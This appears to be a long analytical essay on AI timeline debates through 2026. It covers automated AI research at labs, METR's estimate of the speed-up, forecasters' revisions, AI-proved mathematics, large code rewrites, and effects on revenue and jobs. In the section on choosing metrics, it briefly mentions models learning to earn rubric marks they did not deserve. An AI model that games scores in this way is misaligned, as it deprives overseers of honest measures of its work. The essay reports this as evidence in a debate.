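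OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, is more informative about what the agents can do. The company announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of activity suggested. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), described the agents' performance as uneven.

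In October 2025, Karpathy complained that coding agents were poor at writing code nobody had written before, and so at AI research. According to these reports, a year later agents were doing several days' research work at OpenAI and taking part in nearly all research at Anthropic, so the weakness does not prevent them from being useful in AI research.

Karpathy may still be right about the most original code. A new training method might need a few unusual lines and thousands of ordinary ones that load data, launch experiments and plot results. None of the published figures separates the two. METR's finding about the most important parts of training suggests that people still contribute most where the work is newest. But if METR is right about the pace, AI can greatly speed up research before it masters the unusual code.

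### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation begins with two sources of progress:

capabilities = compute multipliers × training compute

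A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that has the same effect as a certain increase in computing power. Suppose multipliers and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For the total to double to four units while training compute still contributes one, multipliers must contribute three. Since the real proportions are uncertain, Cotra assumes that progress on multipliers became two to three times as fast.

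Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so progress doesn't speed up as much as their work does. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress on multipliers grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because easy improvements run out sooner when research moves faster. That would be like each researcher doing ten days' work in one day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about twelve times as fast.

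Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds this implausible. Tadepalli had earlier endorsed METR's findings and used the same polls, in which staff answered with emoji on Slack. Tadepalli later calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. The figure is consistent with another square-root rule, under which research speed grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. Working seven times as fast would then be equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers, so the company could maintain its original pace with about 2% of its researchers.

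OpenAI had asked its own researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%. But this leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 itself gave, and hypothetical trades are hard to judge. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger than the survey implies, though far smaller than the polls suggest.

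Part of the acceleration may instead come from more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli says it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model of research, doubling experimental compute relative to the previous trend multiplies the pace of progress by 1.24, with everything else unchanged. Tadepalli thinks above-trend growth in experimental compute is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more of it.

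This is a serious objection to METR's figure of 80%, though Tadepalli has no data on Anthropic's experiments. A factor of 1.24 would also explain only part of a doubling, leaving a factor of about 1.6 unexplained. And if Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI would still be an indirect cause. The objection is also a problem for Sutskever, since it implies that research speed is limited by computing power and not only by a shortage of ideas.

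Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which had fallen behind its rivals in the spring of 2026 but caught up when it released Gemini 4. Its figures on automated research looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance already decided which laboratory led, this recovery would be surprising. The comparison covers only released models, though, and Tadepalli thinks DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still behind.

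### Choosing what to measure

Patel's argument depends on having good targets, and Cindy Wu objected that finding them is most of the work. Wu wrote on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Somebody has to turn a vague aim, such as good judgement, into a score that a system cannot raise by cheating, and then build the matching data and tasks. Wu thought Patel had avoided this problem by assuming AI would automate the data too.

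Patel replied that suitable measures already exist, such as pre-training loss and how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that a real improvement in a learning method shows up on many measures, so researchers do not need to find one perfect test.

GPT-6's results on ARC-AGI-3 had already weakened the video game example. The model came close to Patel's target but still could not edit his videos, so it had not gained the general ability he chose the target to measure. METR likewise notes that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of its tests. The rubric experiments, in which models learned to earn marks they did not deserve, also support Wu.

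Loss is a much better target because it is hard to cheat on fresh text. But a company can't tell from a lower loss whether the model can edit a video or run an office. Using several measures makes cheating harder, as Patel suggests, provided they don't all leave out the same thing. Everything he listed is quick to score, while an employer may need months to find out whether a new employee has good judgement.

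### From AI research to other work

Tadepalli also argues that METR's assessment, even if entirely correct, covers only AI research and so leaves open whether automating that research would produce experts in law, medicine or management. People who expect slow progress often agree that AI could become very good at AI research. They doubt that this would produce expertise in other fields, because companies would still have to collect data from all of them.

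Patel said current models were still worse than people at almost everything. But GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly every task, and he expected automated research to produce that much improvement in a single year. He also argued that AI researchers can improve training data without being experts in other fields. His evidence was the study with Han, where he said the gains from data came mostly from better filtering and ways of generating text.

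That study left out the data that companies commission from experts, such as the lawyers and document specialists in Patel's June essay. An automated AI researcher could write a better filter for web pages, but it couldn't learn from the web how one laboratory prepares its slides if nobody there had written it down.

AI could look for a method that learns from a few examples once someone supplies them. Researchers can measure sample efficiency by showing a system ten slides and counting its mistakes on the next hundred. They can also measure forgetting, as Lin and colleagues did in their experiments. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for two of the critics' main complaints, that models need too many examples and that they lose old skills when they learn new ones. It is weaker for a video editor's taste or a manager's judgement, where people disagree about what a good result is and may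 have to wait months to see one.

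## How laboratories and forecasters responded

OpenAI was already planning to automate part of its research when the critics gave their interviews. Around the end of October 2025, about two weeks after Karpathy's interview, the forecasting group Sentinel reported in its weekly roundup, *Trump threatens to send troops to Nigeria and denies Venezuela attack plans* (2025), that OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI later announced that it had met this goal on time.

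### The laboratories' dates

By April 2025, before the argument began, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted general intelligence within five years, according to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Amodei, the most optimistic of the three, had said at Davos that January that AI would be better than almost all people at almost all tasks in two to three years. In reply to Patel in February 2026, he argued that companies might reach that level without solving continual learning.

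The forecast of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has moved closer to Amodei's. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that earlier in 2026 Hassabis expected general intelligence in three to five years, and that by October he expected it in two to three, which would mean about 2028 or 2029. Other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecast, so it is uncertain how far he moved. He sets a demanding standard for general intelligence, which is the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes to test a system by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity.

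Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been less definite, writing in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and possibly more. Three thousand days is a little over eight years. After Karpathy's interview, the commentator John Coogan pointed out that this was about the same as Karpathy's decade. Mowshowitz quotes Coogan in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* and reads Altman the same way. But Altman's tone suggested that little time was left, while people took Karpathy to mean that there was plenty.

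Karpathy tried to prevent this reading by writing afterwards that his timelines were five to ten times as pessimistic as those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of people who dismiss AI. Mowshowitz calculated from Karpathy's ten-year estimate that the party guests must expect general intelligence in one or two years. The people Mowshowitz followed mostly expected it in four to ten. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that expecting general intelligence in a decade now counted as the position against hype, because he thought a decade might be too short to prepare.

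The companies have a commercial interest in predicting that general intelligence will arrive soon. They need investors to pay for data centres years before they earn revenue from them, and Coogan put Oracle's building plans alone at about $300 billion over five years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic despite this interest. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. Nobody knows whether that pattern holds for predictions several years ahead. If it did, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years.

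In November 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in a filing for a share offering that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The company reaches this threshold when AI capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. The statement is more credible than a remark in an interview because a company can be liable for misleading claims in such a filing, although Anthropic also benefits if investors believe that progress is fast.

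### Karpathy's 2%

Karpathy told Patel that he expected the economy to keep growing at about 2% a year even after general intelligence arrives. He reasoned that computers and other major inventions had spread slowly and had never produced a visible jump in growth. He defined general intelligence as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, then limited this to digital work, which he put at 10 to 20% of the economy.

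Mowshowitz thought this assumed general intelligence and then ignored what it would do. He also thought Karpathy's estimate of digital work's share of the economy was far too low. Using figures from an AI model, which cited a 2012 McKinsey report, he estimated that knowledge work makes up about 60% of all tasks. If an hour of it is worth twice as much as an hour of other work, it accounts for 75% of economic value. Even if people kept the hardest parts and AI supplied only 60% of that value, AI would produce 45% of all economic value.

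If AI did 45% of all work at almost no cost and the people who used to do it moved to the other 55%, the economy could produce about 1.8 times as much. If the change took ten years, it would add about 6 percentage points a year to growth. Over thirty years it would add 2 points a year, which would still double Karpathy's 2% rate. Growth would therefore stay near 2% only if companies adopted AI very slowly or the displaced workers found the remaining work very hard to do.

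Karpathy had seen slow adoption himself, since he led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. He described such work as a "march of nines", in which engineers must get from 90% reliability to 99%, then to 99.9%, and so on. Mowshowitz saw the same industry as growing fast but still too small to notice. Waymo, Google's sister company, went from 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. People in the United States take about 100 million taxi and ride-hailing trips a week.

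Patel had also pointed out that consultants and accountants had not become much more productive. Mowshowitz answered that this was a "skill issue", meaning that they weren't using the available tools well. He may be right, but slow adoption would look the same, so his answer partly supports Karpathy. Todd found no large effects on growth or employment by October 2026 either, as most forecasters had expected. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Karpathy and Mowshowitz disagree about what happens after general intelligence arrives.

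Mowshowitz was more convincing about the pace of research. Karpathy expected the next ten years of AI progress to resemble the last ten, with improvements needed in data, hardware and algorithms. Mowshowitz replied that a company can make up for weakness in one of these with strength in another. He suggested imagining that one component, such as the optimizer, had stayed as it was for GPT-3 while everything else kept improving. He also thought AI was already speeding up AI research, which would make progress faster in the next decade than in the last.

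He also rejected Karpathy's idea of a small cognitive core, since he thinks people reason well partly because they know a lot. One of his readers defended the idea with an argument about RL. If a model already remembers the answer to a training problem, RL rewards it for reciting the answer rather than for learning to solve the problem. That is a good reason to keep answers out of the training data, but a weaker reason to remove general knowledge, which a model may need to solve the problem.

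### What the forecasts measure

Forecasters give dates for several different events, and the difference between two forecasts often comes from the events they chose. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses three milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software |
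| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could do all white-collar work |

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds events that are not about ability, such as the first effects on the physical world and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. A company might also build a system months before outsiders can use it.

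Forecasters disagree most about the length of the interval between milestones, so a date for one milestone can't be converted into a date for another by adding a standard interval. Some expect AI to go from automating AI research to surpassing experts in every other field within months, while others expect this to take many years. Which of two forecasters gives the earlier date can also depend on the milestone. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster gave an earlier date than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project for the Automated Coder, but a later one for AI that beats top experts.

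A forecast date can also mean either the most likely year or the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. The two can be far apart because the event could happen decades later than expected but cannot happen before the forecast is made. In August 2026 Lifland put the median for the Automated Coder at January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

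### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The project's forecasters pushed back their timelines during 2025. According to FutureSearch, a company that worked on the original forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder slipped to 2029 and Lifland's to about 2032. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the change to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75% as more data came in.

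Forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and the release of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, his median was November 2027.

For the August forecast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a simple method based on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, which is a gain of 1 over their normal speed. He assumed that this gain would double every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times, a gain of 19:

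months to go = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21

This method gives May 2028, but the date is sensitive to the starting figure. METR had measured speed-ups as small as 1.04 times, which would move the date to spring 2030. However, METR thought its results were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average speed-up of 4 times, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027.

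The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the report to calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

All the update's authors now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group wants companies and governments to slow it, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove the forecasts wrong. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

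Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Assume the recent pace of progress continues without speeding up | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra speed each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
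| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several rely on data from Anthropic. The earliest date also comes from the model that had just failed to predict METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues investigated why but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, it gave later dates. The first method is harder to dismiss because it needs no further acceleration, but it still assumes that METR measured the recent pace correctly.

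### Other forecasts from November 2026

Patel changed his mind three days later, on 13 November 2026. In December 2025 he had expected general intelligence in one or two decades. He now wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. This standard was also stricter than his previous one, which required only the automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

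Mowshowitz thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was slightly less likely than not, and worried that some people expected superintelligence that year. He would still be surprised if companies went ahead at full speed and had nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected much slower change. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He doubted that better AI could keep improving AI research for long if the supply of computing power and real-world data stayed fixed. Both men thought the gap between their probabilities was fairly small, and Erdil thought even his 20% was high enough that governments needed a plan.

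The main forecasts, in order, are:

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman coder | Median slips to 2029 |
| During 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median slips to about 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 |
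| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | In 2 to 3 years |
| 10 November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| 13 November 2026 | Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
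| 18 November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| 27 November 2026 | Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| 27 November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### What changed the forecasters' minds

The critics probably had little influence on forecasters' move to later dates in 2025. Mowshowitz's reply to the Karpathy interview already placed the AI 2027 group at around 2029. In August, before any of the interviews, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that much larger RL runs had produced no very large jump. He had thought AI might by then succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress fell short of that, although the length of task AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days,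 compared with 210 days historically. Greenblatt had already drawn from these measurements much of what Ord would argue two months later.

Forecasters as a group had predicted AI progress in 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close to the result on four of five tests and about 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a cybersecurity test. The surprises came mostly in 2026. Cotra made predictions for the year on 14 January but soon called the ones about software "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

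Some forecasts were far off, including Todd's own. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of his panel. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054.

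The reasons forecasters gave for their revisions support the same reading. The AI Futures Project cited METR's report as the biggest reason for its November revision, and Patel cited the results in mathematics and the measured speed-up of AI research. Patel's case is the clearest because he changed his forecast date while maintaining his criticisms of how models learn.

Forecasters disagreed about whether the reaction to METR was proportionate. Mowshowitz thought many of them were correcting an old mistake, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their internal pace for months and nobody should have needed METR to confirm it. Tadepalli thought they were revising their forecasts too quickly based on evidence that concerned only AI research.

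In their longer-term forecasts, Erdil and Tadepalli both think a lack of data could hold progress back, a concern similar to Sutskever's and Patel's complaints about how much data models need. Kokotajlo accepts that models use data inefficiently, but he expects the problem to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does all the research. Despite his concern about data, Erdil expects that by some point in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

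## Which predictions came true by December 2026

The critics of autumn 2025 were rarely as specific as Erdil, whose predictions for 2027 will be easy to check because he named a games shop and a household chore. Some of their statements described the models of the time, and others were forecasts without dates. The table restates each one as a testable claim and gives a verdict as of early December 2026.

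| Statement | Speaker | Version that one can check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress would continue | Sutskever | Models keep improving through 2026 | Held |
| Current methods would "peter out" | Sutskever | Improvement slows clearly | Not in the first year; otherwise too vague |
| Agents need about a decade to do an employee's work | Karpathy | Most employers still prefer a person until about 2035 | Undecided, but too pessimistic about programming |
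| Models are weak at work not found in their training data | Karpathy | They fail at well-defined problems that nobody has solved | Failed for such problems; undecided for other new work |
| Economic effect lags behind test scores | Sutskever | Scores rise much faster than jobs and output change | Held for jobs, but not for revenue |
| Companies' systems will look alike | Sutskever | The leading models have nearly equal scores | Held, but without the stall he linked it to |
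| Companies will earn huge revenue, perhaps without profits | Sutskever | Sales soar while operating profit stays low or negative | Held for Anthropic in its latest quarter |
| Rivals will cooperate on safety | Sutskever | They take joint steps | Held |
| Companies will become "much more paranoid" | Sutskever | They accept costs or delays for safety | Partly held |
| Laboratories will release something they call continual learning in 2026 | Patel | A release before 31 December | Probably failed |
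| A system that learns as well as a person will arrive in 5 to 20 years | Sutskever | It appears between late 2030 and late 2045 | Undecided |

### Progress and "petering out"

In August 2025, models could complete fewer than half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours. By July 2026, they were completing tasks that take a professional a full day, as podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, rose from below 1% to 100% within the year. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

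In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*, Sutskever said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out." If he meant that they would slow down within a year, he was wrong. But he didn't say how far they would go, and every method stops improving eventually, so no amount of progress in 2026 could refute him.

Sutskever later clarified that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder quotes him, but this is only slightly easier to test. In the interview he had said that the missing part was reliable generalization, and that one symptom was a model that keeps swapping one bug for another. Programmers now trust agents with very large programs, which they could hardly do if this still happened often. But Sutskever didn't name a test that a model with the missing part would pass.

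### New mathematics

Karpathy complained in October 2025 that models kept misunderstanding his unusual code because, as Willison quotes him, they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things". He was describing current models, but he also used this weakness to justify a long timeline, so he evidently expected it to last. Open mathematical problems are a good test of whether it did, because a model cannot have memorized a proof that didn't exist.

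On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November, Claude and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

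The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from a human insight, though they still had to turn it into a proof. The Riemann result had a human co-author from the start, so it is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together.

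Neither result shows how much RL contributed. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they ran for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years. Ord had argued that companies would come to rely on longer reasoning as cheap gains from RL ran out, and would have to pay for that reasoning every time a model was used. Using that much machine time on one problem fits his argument well.

Other results needed less organization. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress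 on about 9% of them without people steering it. This suggests that OpenAI had improved the model itself and not just run more copies, although a single prompt can start a very long search.

Counts of agents, hours and prompts describe how OpenAI used its models, not how it trained them. RL suits mathematics unusually well because a program can check a formal proof, so RL probably contributed a good deal. To measure how much, researchers would have to test the same model with less RL training, fewer agents or shorter reasoning and compare the results.

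Proving theorems is also only part of what mathematicians do. Ord objected that there is little evidence AI can do other parts, such as asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

Patel conceded that AI's progress leaned toward the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples. The blogger djbinder's count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) doesn't support that example. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. The count also lists 32 of the top 100 problems as solved in six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

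Some of the proofs contain new ideas. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, in a comment that appears in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), says that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a completely new construction. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to certain problems. Ord's point still holds, because a new construction is not a new field, but the weakness Karpathy described did not last, at least for problems that somebody has already stated precisely.

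### Large software projects

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude, supervised by one engineer, took 11 days to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of Zig. Nine months earlier, Karpathy had found agents of little use on nanochat, which has about 8,000 lines.

GitHub's project was larger and took longer. The company rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer directed most of the work, with a team's support. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports the engineer's estimates that the AI bill was about $120,000 and that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

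These projects show that agents can work coherently through a long job, which many people doubted in 2025. They are weaker evidence that agents can write original code. In a rewrite, the old program already defines what the new one must do, and a programmer can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, which is close to a verifiable reward. Nanochat was small, but Karpathy had arranged its code in a way the models had rarely seen. An agent that can translate half a million ordinary lines might still try to replace his unusual ones.

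### Karpathy's decade

Journalists and investors drew large conclusions from Karpathy's interview. In *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, Coacci (2025) offered the ten-year estimate to employees worried about losing their jobs to agents. Fortune (2025) quoted the head of a prediction-market company, who wrote that if the interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

In a post cited in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, Karpathy said he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. He called this the biggest change in his roughly two decades of programming and said agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December.

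According to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Karpathy wrote on 26 December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and he compared the upheaval in his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. By March 2026 he had almost stopped writing code by hand. He now worried about not using enough tokens, much as he had worried about leaving his GPUs idle when he was a doctoral student.

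Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Seven months earlier, he had found agents inadequate for this kind of work. He now also has a professional interest in their success.

Karpathy changed his mind about how useful agents were for programming, but The Decoder and Wiblin overstate the change when they describe it as a complete reversal. He already used agents every day in October 2025, and in the post about his new habits he still told programmers to "watch them like a hawk". He wrote that agents made wrong assumptions and built on them, did not ask when they were confused, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The Decoder reports no new date for an agent that can do an employee's job in general.

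Karpathy told Patel that his standard for an agent was one that you would treat "almost like an employee or an intern". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz agreed that calling 2025 the year of agents was premature but thought the label was defensible for coding. OpenAI's automated "research intern" now does well-defined research tasks under human direction, so agents partly meet Karpathy's standard in a second field.

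Elsewhere the evidence favours Karpathy. In November 2026 GPT-6 still could not work as Patel's video editor. Wiblin describes experiments in which agents run simulated vending machines, live events, and a real café and shop, where they must deal with staff, suppliers and official forms. He found that models still struggled with such complex tasks. He counts the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general intelligence.

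### Learners that keep learning

In a December 2025 essay, Patel expected laboratories to release something they called continual learning during 2026, which is the nearest deadline among the predictions. As of early December 2026, assistants still relied on saved notes, but a company could still give that name to a memory feature in the remaining three and a half weeks.

Sutskever has said little in public since his interview, apart from his remark in July that his company had research worth scaling up. In August Globes reported that some of his investors were pressing him to show progress toward a product. Neither the remark nor the report suggests that he has changed his estimate of 5 to 20 years.

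Sutton's later comments are more favorable to language models than his interview with Patel was. According to Sequoia Capital, he now credits them with about a quarter of intelligence. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are consistent with his view, because he had told Patel that mathematics was a special case. He gave no date for his prediction that other methods will overtake language models.

### Revenue, use and jobs

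Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the economic effect of AI seemed "dramatically behind" its test scores. This remark also described the present. He expected that companies would later spread AI through the economy until people felt its effects strongly.

Revenue has caught up fastest. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). In July, Wiblin had cited an annualized growth rate of 8,400%, which would have made the company's revenue equal to world output in 2028. Quarterly growth then fell from about 144% to about 47%, or roughly 370% a year.

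Sutskever also predicted that competition between similar products would hold profits down. The filing fits the prediction about profits, as Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter after an operating profit in the previous one. However, Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

Revenue measures what customers pay rather than how much they benefit, and most people pay nothing. According to a Microsoft report cited by 凤凰网, 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The figure was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates but averaged 16.2% in poorer countries. Karpathy roughly estimated in October that 20 million people, or one in 400, used the best available models for complex projects, and that perhaps 5,000 had access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories. If he is right, few people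 can see what those systems can do.

The effect on jobs is much less clear. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

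The decline began more than a year before OpenAI released o1, so agents trained by RL cannot have started it, though they may have made it worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement...* (August 2026) that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, in contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) adds that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

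Some people expected this lag for reasons unrelated to RL. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI begins to improve itself. Patel's simpler reason is that information technology is about 1% of the economy and well-defined programming is a small part of that. His figure is rough, but it explains how AI can transform programming and barely change national statistics. One of his readers, who uses AI at work every day, objected that dramatic accounts of progress were "not what I am seeing at all".

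### Similar products

When Patel asked what stalling would look like, Sutskever predicted that the companies' systems would "all look very similar". Their scores are now similar. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was three points behind on another index. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score above 97%.

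Models with equal scores can still differ in ways that matter to users. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra is intelligent but became less useful in many ways, and he continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5.

Similarity among rivals also turned out to be a poor sign of stalling, since it came in a year of fast progress. Sutskever himself gave the likely explanation later in the same interview with Patel, when he said that after one company makes an advance, the others scramble to produce something similar. Rivals can therefore resemble one another either because they are all stuck or because they all copy quickly.

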